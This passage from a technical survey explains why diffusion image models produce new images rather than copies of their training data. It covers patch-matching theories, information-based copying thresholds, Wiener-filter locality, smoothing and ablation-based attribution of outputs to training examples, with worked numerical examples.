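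The timing is specific to lazy networks. In the U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues, copies appeared far sooner, after a time proportional to the size of the training set. Their simplified model tracks the losses and does not count copies, so its slow stage may correspond more closely to overfitting than to copying. The lazy networks are also much weaker generators than U-Nets. The stages covered by the sampling proof end soon after overfitting begins, and during them the lazy networks can only produce Gaussian samples. A Gaussian fitted to photographs of faces does not produce convincing faces.

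In ordinary regression, developers stop training early so that the model does not fit random errors in its labels. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to diffusion models in high dimension, because one training example dominates the average, so the target for a given input is practically fixed.

### Noisy targets do not explain the new images

The proposal that random targets keep a network from fitting the exact average, known as generalisation through variance, depends on how much those targets vary. Bertrand and colleagues measured this in flow matching, where the input at time t is a mixture:

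(1 − t) × noise + t × image

The target is a direction from the noise towards an image. In a two-dimensional toy dataset, the direction for a single example differed from the average direction until fairly late in the process. For CIFAR-10, the two directions were already almost identical before t = 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues think it was misleading that support for the proposal had come largely from low-dimensional examples, where the targets do vary.

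They trained models on the average instead of on single images. Using the whole dataset at every step would have taken too much computation, so they averaged over 128, 256 or 1,000 images, always including the one that had produced the noisy input. They prove that this gives the right target on average, with less variance than the usual method. On CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels, the less random targets gave slightly better FID scores on both training and test images.

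This is strong evidence that random targets are not needed for good samples. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because FID doesn't penalise copying. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained on 1,000 images had a good FID on test images even though it copied its training set. But if random targets were the main protection against copying, one would expect them to matter most where they vary most, and for images they vary little during most of the process.

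Bertrand and colleagues investigated where new images come from by training a 34-million-parameter U-Net on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and comparing it with the exact optimum. With 10 images, the network matched the optimum closely. With more images, it differed from the optimum around t = 0.15 and near the very end. With about 3,000 images or more, the samples differed clearly from their nearest training images.

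A hybrid sampler showed that generating new images depends on the network's early departure from the exact optimum. The sampler followed the exact optimum up to a chosen time and the trained network after that. If it switched at t = 0.2 or earlier, the images were as new as those from the network alone. Switching at t = 0.4 was too late for even a network that generalises well to change the result, and the images were almost the same as those from the exact optimum, which are training images.

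These times fit the finding that copying depends on intermediate noise levels. At time t, the ratio of noise to image strength is (1 − t)/t, or 4 at t = 0.2 and 1.5 at t = 0.4. Dodson and colleagues swapped their two denoisers at noise levels between 0.14 and 8.4, a range that contains both values if the two papers scale pixels alike. In the reverse swap, the network trained on 1,000 images replaced the one trained on 50,000 at these levels alone, and the share of samples that were copies rose from zero to 92.2%.

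### New images that the model repeats

*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) used the theory of associative memory to predict that, as the training set grows, a model passes through an intermediate stage between copying and producing a different image every time. An associative memory stores patterns and recovers one from a damaged version. Each stored pattern is a low point of an energy function, and the memory recovers a pattern by moving downhill. When the memory holds too many patterns, new low points form that match none of them. Researchers call these spurious states and usually regard them as a defect.

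The link to diffusion models is that adding noise to a finite training set gives a distribution with the energy

E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

which has the same form as the energy of a modern associative memory. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 1. At a noise level of 0.2, the energy has a low point close to each of them. At 0.6, the two have merged into a single low point at 0.5, which is not in the training set.

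With the exact optimum, this new low point would split in two again as the noise fell, and the sampler would end at 0 or 1. A trained network could keep the low point if it failed to represent the split. The theory therefore suggests what to look for, but, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, experiments must determine whether finite networks produce such states.

They trained models on 38 amounts of data from each of four image collections, and drew four times as many samples as there were training images. A sample counted as memorised if it was very close to a training image, as spurious if it was very close to another sample but not to a training image, and as generalised otherwise. The distances fell into two fairly distinct groups, which gave natural thresholds.

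On all four datasets, the share of memorised samples fell and the share of generalised samples rose as the training set grew. Spurious samples were most common around the transition from memorisation to generalisation and became rarer afterwards. One model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although its training examples had two sleeves or none.

The stages are easier to see in two dimensions. Pham and colleagues trained models on points from a circle. With two training points, the learned energy had minima at those points. With nine, it had minima in new places, and with 1,000, the minima formed a continuous ring.

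Finding no duplicate does not prove that a sample comes from a continuous range. A model with a large but finite stock of new images would repeat itself so rarely that it could appear to generalise. Arora and Zhang needed hundreds of samples to find repeated faces in GANs for the same reason. However, the overall pattern did not change when Pham and colleagues generated up to eight times as many samples as there were training images. They also estimated how far noise could push each sample before the model no longer returned to it. This distance was largest for memorised samples, smaller for spurious ones and smallest for generalised ones, as the theory predicts. For Stable Diffusion, they show only a few hand-picked candidates, which suggest that large models may produce repeated new images but do not show how often.

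### Two models with no photographs in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tracked the same change by comparing their pairs of denoisers, each trained on separate CelebA photographs, across training sets of different sizes. They reduced the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near duplicates.

| Photographs in each set | Result from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each model returns photographs from its own set |
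| 1,000 | Each model produces a distorted version of one of its photographs |
| 100,000 | Both models produce nearly the same new face |

Removing duplicates matters because a photograph in both sets could have made the models agree by copying it. Each model trained on 100,000 photographs also removed noise from test images as accurately as from training images. Models trained on 100 bedroom photographs produced images that combined patches from several of them. Networks of a different type, with about a tenth of the parameters, also produced nearly identical new images when trained on different sets of 20,000 smaller bedroom pictures.

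For some starting noise, the two models still produced different faces, with their estimates diverging around the middle of sampling. All models were trained for 1,000 passes over their data, so the experiment does not show whether the models trained on 100,000 photographs would begin copying them and producing different faces from each other if trained for much longer.

### What two models can agree on

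Agreement does not show that the shared result is correct, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a case in which a network's result was incorrect. They trained a denoiser on 100,000 pictures of disks that varied in position (two coordinates), size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. Because the pictures vary in only five ways, an ideal denoiser at low noise can remove all noise except along those five directions, which makes the smallest possible error about 5σ². The trained network left extra noise in wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background. This kind of network came much closer to the theoretical limit on pictures made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, which suit it better.

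Nobody knows the ideal denoiser for real faces, so such errors are hard to detect. The linear models of Maillard and Goldt can agree with each other while missing the main direction of their data, which has extra variance β. Each model estimates the covariance matrix from n examples in d dimensions, and produces a sample by multiplying a random vector by the square root of this estimate. Three quantities, each between 0 and 1, describe the models' behaviour.

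The first quantity is the similarity between a sample and the training example most like it. With one training example, it is 1. With n > 1 examples and no correction to the estimated covariance, it is about √(2 log n / n), or 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, d, so copying fades after relatively few examples even when d is very large.

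The second is agreement, the average similarity between samples that two separately trained models produce from the same random vector. It depends on n/d, the ratio of training examples to dimensions, and becomes substantial when the two numbers are close.

The third measures whether two models have found the same main direction. It is zero until n/d reaches 1/β², and above that threshold it is

Q = (β²·n/d − 1) / (β(1 + β·n/d))

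With β = 0.5 again, the main direction has one and a half times the variance of the others, and the threshold is 4. At n/d = 8, the numerator is 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1 and the denominator is 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5, so Q is 0.4. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of data, next to the agreement from their formula.

| Examples per dimension, n/d | Agreement between samples | Agreement on the main direction |
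|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.94 |

A stronger main direction reverses the order. If β is 4, the threshold is 1/16, and the models find the main direction long before their samples agree.

In Maillard and Goldt's model, high agreement still guarantees that the learned distribution is close to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension. This measure averages over all directions, so an error in a single direction hardly affects it. A measure of the error in the worst direction remains large until the models have found the main direction.

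Photographs are less simple, because their broad patterns of light and dark vary far more than their fine details. Any two models quickly learn these patterns, whether or not they also learn what the images show. To remove this effect, Maillard and Goldt split images into waves of different frequencies, scaled each frequency to the same variance, and measured how the frequencies vary together. They also randomly shifted the waves in each CelebA photograph, which preserves the strength of every frequency but destroys the relations between them. Linear models fitted to separate halves of the scrambled data agreed as well as before, while the corrected measure stayed close to zero.

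They then applied the corrected measure to samples from real diffusion models, their own and those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. For both, the measure rose sharply once the training set was large enough. The face models therefore did learn this shared structure, which the similarity of their samples alone could not have shown. The measure covers only the strongest relation between frequencies, so two models could score well on it and still both miss something rarer.

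## Diffusion models as matchers of image patches

Two diffusion models trained on separate sets of photographs can produce nearly the same new face, so something other than copying whole photographs must determine their output. One proposal applies nearest-neighbour matching to small image patches instead. Different patches would then match different training images, and the whole picture might resemble none of them. Researchers can calculate the proposal's formula from the training set and compare the result with a network's output, one image at a time.

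### The local denoiser

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out which denoiser has the lowest training loss among all those that share two properties of convolutional networks. The first, locality, means that each output pixel depends only on nearby parts of the input. The second, translation equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere.

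With locality alone, the best estimate for a pixel p takes three steps:

1. Take the patch of the noisy image centred on p, for example 5 by 5 pixels.
2. Measure its squared distance dᵢ(p) from the patch in the same place in each training image xᵢ, and turn the distances into weights.
3. Average the training images' values at p, using these weights.

In symbols, the weights and the output are

wᵢ(p) = exp(−dᵢ(p)/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ(p)/2σ²)

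output(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) xᵢ(p)

This is the formula for the empirical optimal denoiser, except that the distances are between patches instead of whole images. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights.

If the denoiser is also equivariant, the patch can match training patches from any position. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 positions each, which gives about 51 million patches. Equivariance without locality would add little, because the best denoiser could only return shifted copies of whole training images. Most convolutional networks add a border of zeros around the image, which lets the network detect the edges. Kamb and Ganguli therefore use a version in which edge patches match only edge patches and corner patches match only corner patches.

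### New pictures from two training images

Suppose the training set contains one black image and one white image. Each image has two halves, and each half is a single number, 0 for black or 1 for white. The noisy image is (0.2, 0.9) and the noise level is 0.5.

The exact optimal denoiser compares whole images. The squared distance is 0.85 to the black image and 0.65 to the white one, so the white image gets 60% of the weight and both halves get the same estimate. The local denoiser treats each half as a separate patch, so it can give more weight to the black image on the left and to the white image on the right.

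| | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Estimate from whole images | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Estimate from patches | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| End of sampling with whole images | 1 | 1 |
| End of sampling with patches | 0 | 1 |

The local sampler produces a half-black, half-white picture, which is not in the training set. If the images had 16 separate patches instead of two, the same two training images would allow 65,536 different pictures.

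Real patches overlap, which rules out many combinations. Kamb and Ganguli consider a black image and a white image with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The sampler can produce only images in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. A lone white pixel cannot appear on a black background, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black, but large black and white areas can lie side by side.

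They also prove in general that if the sampler settles on a final image, each pixel has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch closest to the patch around that pixel. Sampling with this formula is therefore literally nearest-neighbour matching, but for each pixel separately.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar formula for images made of discrete tokens, where the distance between two patches is the number of tokens that differ. A training set can cover the possible patches far more easily than the possible images, because there are only 512 black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels but 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

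### Predicting individual outputs

The formula takes a patch size for each noise level, and Kamb and Ganguli chose these sizes to fit the trained networks. The best-fitting patches were large at the start of sampling and less than about 5 pixels wide near the end. They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r². An r² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than the average pixel value. For small convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 or faces, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96.

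The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. When the patches are less than 5 pixels wide, two distant regions can each turn into a leg because the patches contain no information about how many legs the picture already has.

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which let any part of an image affect any other. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was only about 0.77, although the exact optimum scored much lower, at 0.48.

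Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, compared local denoisers with diffusion transformers and U-Nets that use attention, and found median r² values of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement was highest early in training, after 10 to 30 passes over the training data, and then slowly declined.

### Evidence from denoising errors

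Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently arrived at a similar formula by studying how trained networks differ from the exact optimum. They compared four networks with different architectures, including transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. The networks' estimates were close to the optimum at very low and very high noise, but far from it at noise levels between about 0.3 and 10, where the networks made similar errors. This range overlaps with the one in which Dodson and colleagues could turn copying on or off by swapping denoisers.

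Niedoba and colleagues also measured how strongly each output pixel depended on each input pixel. Half of the total sensitivity came from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels at a noise level of 0.03, and from a patch of 13 by 13 pixels at a noise level of 30.

Networks work locally even though the exact optimum depends on the whole image. On noisy training images, a local method does nearly as well as the exact optimum for much of the noise range. At low noise, even a small patch is enough to identify the training image it came from. At very high noise, even the whole image is not enough, and both methods return roughly the average training image. The training loss therefore penalises a local method mainly at intermediate noise levels.

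During sampling, the noisy image usually doesn't come from a training image, and the two methods give different answers. In this setting, the network's output was closer to averages of training patches than to the exact optimum at all noise levels below 3.

Niedoba and colleagues then built a complete sampler by averaging the estimates from overlapping patches. From the same starting noise, it produced images with similar layouts and colours to a diffusion network's but more visible flaws, because small errors in the middle of sampling built up. Measured with SSCD, the network trained to recognise copies, the patch sampler's images had an average similarity of 0.55 to the diffusion networks' images, compared with 0.34 for the exact optimum.

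### How much a patch reveals

A patch prevents copying only if it contains too little information to identify a single training image. Hunt and colleagues turned this into an exact condition for any denoiser that estimates each pixel from a restricted observation.

Suppose an observation, such as a noisy patch, carries I nats of information about the clean image behind it. Seeing the observation typically makes the true source about e^I times as likely as before, whereas an unrelated image has no such advantage on average. If the source is one of n training images, its share of the total weight is therefore roughly

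e^I / (e^I + n)

This is close to 1 when I is well above ln n, and close to 0 when I is well below it. The boundary between copying and generalising is therefore

I = ln n

Below the boundary, the entropy of the weights is ln n − I. The weight perplexity, or effective number of examples, is the exponential of this entropy, n·e^(−I). For 50,000 training images, ln n is about 10.8.

| Information in the observation (nats) | Remaining entropy | Effective number of examples |
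|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 5.8 | about 340 |
| 8 | 2.8 | about 17 |
| 10.8 or more | 0 | 1 |

The quantity I is the information about images from the underlying distribution, so it can exceed ln n, unlike the mutual information that Bozkurt and colleagues measured in VAEs.

Hunt and colleagues proved the entropy formula in the limit of large training sets and high-dimensional observations, under mild conditions. They also calculated the entropy for 5-by-5-pixel patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The results were consistent with the formula, although for real images they could only calculate an upper bound on the information.

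When the observation is the whole image, the condition agrees with earlier work. For Gaussian data with variance v in each of d coordinates, the information is

I = (d/2) ln(1 + v/σ²)

Setting this equal to ln n gives the formula that Biroli and colleagues found, by comparing volumes, for the collapse onto a single example. For a patch, d is the number of values in the patch. With 50,000 training images, the collapse for whole colour images of 32 by 32 pixels happens when the noise is about twelve times the data's standard deviation. For patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which have 75 values each, it happens at about 1.7 times, and for patches of 3 by 3 at about 0.9 times. Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so a real patch carries less information than the formula assumes and the collapse happens at even lower noise.

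Larger patches carry more information and stronger noise removes it, so each noise level has a critical patch size at which I equals ln n. Hunt and colleagues point out that above this size, denoising becomes a nearest-neighbour search. Far below it, the patch leaves out useful context, so the best patch size is usually close to the critical one. In one of their examples, at a noise level of 1, patches 7 pixels wide worked best on an unseen image. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but did poorly on the unseen one.

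At high noise, the critical width grows in proportion to σ√(ln n). This helps explain why the patch size that matches trained networks' behaviour shrinks during sampling, as the noise falls. In natural images, the distance over which pixels provide useful information about each other grows with the noise at almost the same rate, so a local denoiser can use most of this information without copying.

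Hunt and colleagues conclude that larger images require only modestly more data. According to their formula, the logarithm of the number of training images must grow in proportion to the image width raised to a small power, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the power is 0.2 and 50,000 images are just enough at one width, about 250,000 are enough at twice that width. For the exact optimum, by contrast, the required number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

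This applies to the weights for a single pixel. When they are concentrated on one training image, the pixel takes its value from that image, but other pixels may take theirs from other images. At the very end of sampling, almost any patch is enough to identify its closest match, which agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's theorem. The picture can therefore be new even if the effective number is 1 at every pixel.

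### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attributed locality to convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the statistics of the training images instead. They point out that transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, and that most U-Nets can use the whole image.

Their argument starts from the best denoiser whose output is a linear function of its input, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into the principal components of the training set, which are patterns of pixels that vary together, and shrinks each component by the factor

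λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the variance of the training images along that component. At a noise level of 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the filter mostly averages each pixel with its neighbours. As the noise falls, it uses a smaller neighbourhood. The filter depends only on the data, yet it is local in much the same way as a trained network.

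Lukoianov and colleagues found that a U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had similar sensitivity patterns, both close to the filter's. On centred photographs of faces, the pattern depended on the pixel's position and could extend across the face, for instance from one eye to the other.

They then tested whether changing the data would change the pattern. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that the pixels along the W varied together. A convolutional U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity pattern, which persisted even at low noise, where sensitivity is normally limited to nearby pixels.

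This shows that convolution does not force a U-Net to work locally, but architecture can still limit what a network learns. In Kamb and Ganguli's experiments, the ResNet, a simpler convolutional network, could use at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32-by-32 image at each step, while the U-Net could use all of it. When both were trained on the same faces, the U-Net generated faces with better structure. The formula that matched patches only at the same position predicted the U-Net's output better than the version that allowed matches from other positions, while the reverse was true for the ResNet.

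*Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) describes a more extreme case, a two-layer convolutional network trained on large pictures that were either mostly red or mostly blue. The pictures it generated had the right local variations but no consistent overall colour. The same network captured the overall colour with a different noising process.

Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but argue that its main role is to capture patterns already in the data. Both sets of experiments fit the view that the architecture limits which pixels a network can use, while the training images determine which of those pixels are useful.

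### What a good prediction proves

Lukoianov and colleagues used the Wiener filter to choose the patches for a new version of the local formula. Each output pixel's patch includes only the input pixels that the filter gives enough weight, so the patch can have any shape. They compared this version with earlier ones, again by giving each formula and a trained network the same starting noise.

In those tests on CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula had an r² of only 0.30, whereas they had reported about 0.90 for their own U-Net. The networks and test procedures differed, so it's safer to compare formulas within a single study. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compared all the main versions using the same fully trained network and 1,000 starting noise patterns. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10.

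| Method | r² | Mean squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| Square patches, same position only | 0.58 | 7.17 |
| Square patches, any position | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Patches shaped by a network's sensitivity | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Patches shaped by the Wiener filter | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Sensitivity-shaped patches, tuned and with extra images | 0.76 | 3.70 |
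| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

All the patch formulas predict the outputs of fully trained networks much better than the exact optimum does, which is strong evidence that the networks do not match whole images. It is weaker evidence that they match patches, because the Wiener filter, which does no matching and uses only the mean and covariance of the training set, has a higher r² than every untuned patch formula. By squared error, however, several patch formulas do better than the filter.

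The tuned version also warrants some caution because it is less independent of trained networks than a formula calculated from the training set alone. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted its patches to fit another network's outputs and doubled its stock of images with samples from that network. Even so, it predicted the network's outputs far less accurately than a second network did.

### Smoothing and adaptive filters

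Other researchers explain new images without patches. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, note that the exact optimum changes abruptly at low noise. Near the midpoint between two training images, a tiny change in the input can move nearly all the weight from one to the other. They argue that a network learns a smoother function, in which several nearby images still share the weight, so the sampler can end between them.

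One can produce the same effect deliberately by dividing the scores in the softmax by a number called the temperature. Suppose the training examples are 0 and 1, the noise level is 0.1 and the input is 0.4. The example 0 normally gets 99.995% of the weight, but with a temperature of 20 it gets 62%. Zhou and colleagues propose raising the temperature as the noise falls, because a fixed temperature may only delay the collapse.

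Smoothing may also explain why networks tend to copy isolated or repeated images. An isolated image has no close neighbours to share the weight, and a repeated image shares it partly with its own copies.

Smoothing over whole images and matching patches would produce different kinds of novelty. In the example with a black and a white image, smoothing would produce shades of grey, while patch matching can produce a picture that is half black and half white. Trousers with three legs look more like a failure to coordinate patches than a blend of whole images. Niedoba and colleagues also tested an earlier smoothing method in their 2024 experiments. Its samples had an average similarity of only 0.23 to the networks' samples, less than the exact optimum's samples had. This result doesn't rule out Zhou and colleagues' explanation, because their temperature smooths the function differently from that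 method.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain generalisation by geometry-adaptive bases. In their account, a trained denoiser shrinks noise along a set of patterns, much as a Wiener filter does, but the patterns change with each image and resemble waves that follow its contours. The Wiener filter uses the same patterns for every image, and the patch formulas also use patches whose shapes do not depend on the image.

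Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sensitivity patterns are a strong assumption, and Niedoba and colleagues suggest adapting the patches to each input as a next step. The adaptive-basis and patch explanations may be compatible, because one describes how a network filters an image and the other describes which training data would give a similar result. Hunt and colleagues argue that work on smoothing and adaptive bases has not yet accurately predicted individual outputs across a wide range of standard datasets.

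### Parts that have to fit together

Patch matching has most difficulty explaining how distant parts of a picture come to agree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, analysed when a local denoiser fails. They divide a noisy picture into a small patch A, its surroundings B and the rest of the picture C, and measure

I(A; C | B)

This is the information that the rest of the picture adds about the patch once the surroundings are known. If it is zero, using the rest of the picture would not make a local denoiser more accurate.

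In a dataset of zebras and leopards, the surroundings of a patch show at low noise whether the animal has stripes or spots. At very high noise, even the whole picture doesn't show which animal it is. At levels in between, the surroundings may no longer identify the animal while the whole picture still does, so denoising the patch requires information from further away.

Liu and colleagues prove that this period lies within speciation, the stage of sampling when a picture's broad class becomes fixed. Their proof assumes that the class explains at least a fixed share of the dependence between distant parts of the picture. In support of this assumption, they found that Stable Diffusion 3's local and full predictions differed less on average when the model was given a description of the picture.

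*Scaling Non-Parametric Sampling with Representation* tests explicit patch copying with a sampler that starts from an 8-by-8 piece of a real image and fills in the surrounding pixels one at a time. For each pixel, the sampler finds training patches that match the part already drawn, picks one at random and copies its centre pixel. With local matching alone, it drew tangles of strokes instead of digits. Limiting the search to patches from a similar position moved the strokes to the centre, but many remained broken. The digits became coherent when the sampler also required patches to have similar high-level features, extracted by a separately trained network.

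The sampler copies every pixel from a known source, so each picture can be traced back to the images it came from. One digit combined a left stroke from images of the digit 3 with a right stroke from images of 5 and 6. The sky in a picture of a ship came largely from photographs of aeroplanes. Copying patches can therefore produce plausible new pictures, but the sampler also needed guidance about the whole image. On CIFAR-10, its quality scores were well below those of an early diffusion model.

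In trained diffusion models, attention may provide some of this guidance. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with the U-Net that had attention, the two most often produced pictures with similar layouts. The formula produced a patchwork, while the network turned much the same patchwork into a recognisable object on a smoother background.

It is also unclear why agreement with the formula declines later in training. The networks could be learning how distant parts of an image fit together, or starting to fit individual training images. Either would lower r², so the decline alone does not show which is happening. Niedoba and colleagues tested only datasets whose images generally have a single subject, and they caution that more complex images may need further changes to the formulas.

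### Nearest neighbours of a different kind

The patch results support only a modified form of the nearest-neighbour interpretation, because the closest training patch determines a single pixel and neighbouring pixels may come from different training images. The resulting picture can therefore be absent from the training set even though every pixel value comes from it.

The formula also describes only what a network outputs, not how it computes that output. A trained network does not search a list of 51 million patches while it generates an image. It may have learned regularities that produce similar results, as the success of the Wiener filter suggests.

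Niedoba and colleagues propose using the patch weights to identify the training images that influence a sample, which could help with copyright and licensing questions. This would work best for unusual patches. Thousands of training images may contain almost the same patch of blue sky, for example, and if the closest match were missing, the next closest would give nearly the same pixel.

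## Removing training examples to see which outputs change

Researchers can test whether a generated picture depends on particular training examples by removing those examples, retraining the model and generating the picture again from the same noise. If the picture changes more than it would from retraining alone, it depended on something they removed.

How much any one training example affects an output and how many examples must be removed before the output changes are separate questions, and finding the nearest example may not answer either. Suppose a generator returns the average of 100 training numbers, ten of them 1 and ninety of them 0.

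| Numbers removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| One 0 | 0.101 |
| One 1 | 0.091 |
| One 1 and nine 0s | 0.100 |
| All ten 1s | 0 |

The training number nearest to the output is 0, but removing a 0 has almost no effect. Removing a 1 changes the output more than any other single removal, but still by less than 0.01. Removing all ten 1s changes the output completely, while removing ten numbers has no effect if each value's share of the training set stays the same.

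### The probability of an example left out of training

van den Burg and Williams score each training example by how much training on it raises the probability that the model gives to it:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ)

Here D is the training set, and P is an average over several training runs, because each run is partly random. A score of 0 means training on the example did not change its probability. A score of 10 means training on the example made it about 22,000 times as likely.

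Computing this exactly would require retraining the model at least once for every example. Instead, van den Burg and Williams divided the training set at random into ten parts, trained ten models that each lacked one part, and repeated the procedure ten times. Each example was therefore used to train 90 of the 100 models and left out of the other ten. This takes far less computation, but every model lacks a tenth of the data, so an example's near duplicates are sometimes missing along with it.

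For a convolutional VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring images looked odd, but others looked ordinary. In a VAE trained on MNIST, one image of a digit had a log-probability of about −178 when it was left out of the training data and −97 when it was included. The higher value was about average for other images of the same digit, so including this image in the training data moved its log-probability from an extreme outlier to a typical value.

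That VAE showed no gap between its training and test losses, which many researchers would take as a sign that it had not memorised anything. When van den Burg and Williams used a higher learning rate, a gap appeared, but the highest memorisation scores were already large by then. Early stopping would therefore not have prevented all the memorisation.

They also compared the scores with a nearest-neighbour measure. For each training photograph in CelebA, they divided the distance to the nearest validation photograph by the distance to the nearest generated one. A ratio above 1 means that the generated photograph is closer, which might suggest copying. The ratios did not correlate strongly with the memorisation scores. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the ratio depends on which samples the model happens to generate. But a generated face can also be close to a training face that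 the model would have modelled equally well without training on it.

These scores measure how training on an example changes that example's own probability. Tracing a generated picture to its sources requires measuring how removing training examples changes that picture.

### The largest change that one removal can cause

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measure this with the counterfactual radius:

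radius(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

Here y is the picture from the full model, and yᵢ is the picture that a model trained without unit i generates from the same noise and prompt. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The distance d can compare pixels or learned features. If the radius is zero, removing any single unit would have left the picture unchanged, and Dai and Gifford call such a picture unattributable.

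If each of 50,000 images is a unit, training one model on all the data and another without each unit would require 50,001 models. Dai and Gifford avoid this by building the generator as an ensemble of diffusion models, called components, trained independently on different parts of the data. At each denoising step, the ensemble averages the components' estimates. To remove a unit, a process they call ablation, they switch off every component that trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest. Because the remaining components never trained on the unit, ablation shows the effect of removing it directly, whereas an influence function estimates that effect.

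It is difficult to remove one unit without losing others. Dai and Gifford give each unit a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component. A component trains on the unit only if the component's digit is 1. Every codeword has the same number of 1s. With four components and two 1s per codeword, there are six possible codewords, enough for six units.

To work out a radius, suppose each picture is a single number, generation takes one step, and the four components estimate 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The full ensemble outputs their average, 0.5.

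| Unit removed | Codeword | Components switched off | Components left | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The largest change is 0.2, so the radius is 0.2. Removing A leaves component 3, which was trained on B, D and F, and component 4, which was trained on C, E and F. Together they still cover every unit except A. Another unit could disappear along with A only if all its components were also A's components, which is impossible for two different codewords with the same number of 1s. If B's codeword were 1000, removing A would also remove B.

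Each additional component roughly doubles the number of possible codewords. If half the digits are 1s, four components allow 6 codewords, ten allow 252 and twenty allow 184,756. N units therefore need only about log N components, and nineteen are enough for 50,000 images. The main ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of this work, had 22 or 24 components, each trained on about half the data. The method saves training time, but finding the exact radius of one picture still requires generating it again for every unit.

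### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included digits, clothing, faces and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged the radii. They measured distance both in pixels and semantically, using features from a network called OpenCLIP that reflect what a picture shows. By both measures, the average radius fell as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law,

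average radius ≈ a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of training images, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. The R² of the fit, which would be 1 if training-set size explained all the variation, was 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance. Much of the semantic variation therefore has other causes. One is probably the type of image, because the smallest and largest training sets came from different collections.

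For 16 of the ensembles, each unit was a single image. For six, it was all the images of one person, and for two, all the works of one artist. In all three cases, the radii were significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The evidence is weakest for artists because the type of art changed along with the number of images. The smaller set was 1,336 images from MetFaces, a collection of faces in artworks, and the larger was 50,000 images from ArtBench, which covers art more broadly.

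Dai and Gifford also checked whether the ensembles caused the decline. They trained one ordinary diffusion model on 256 MNIST digits and another on 1,024, then trained 1,280 more models, each leaving out a different image from one of the two sets. The radii were again significantly smaller for the larger set.

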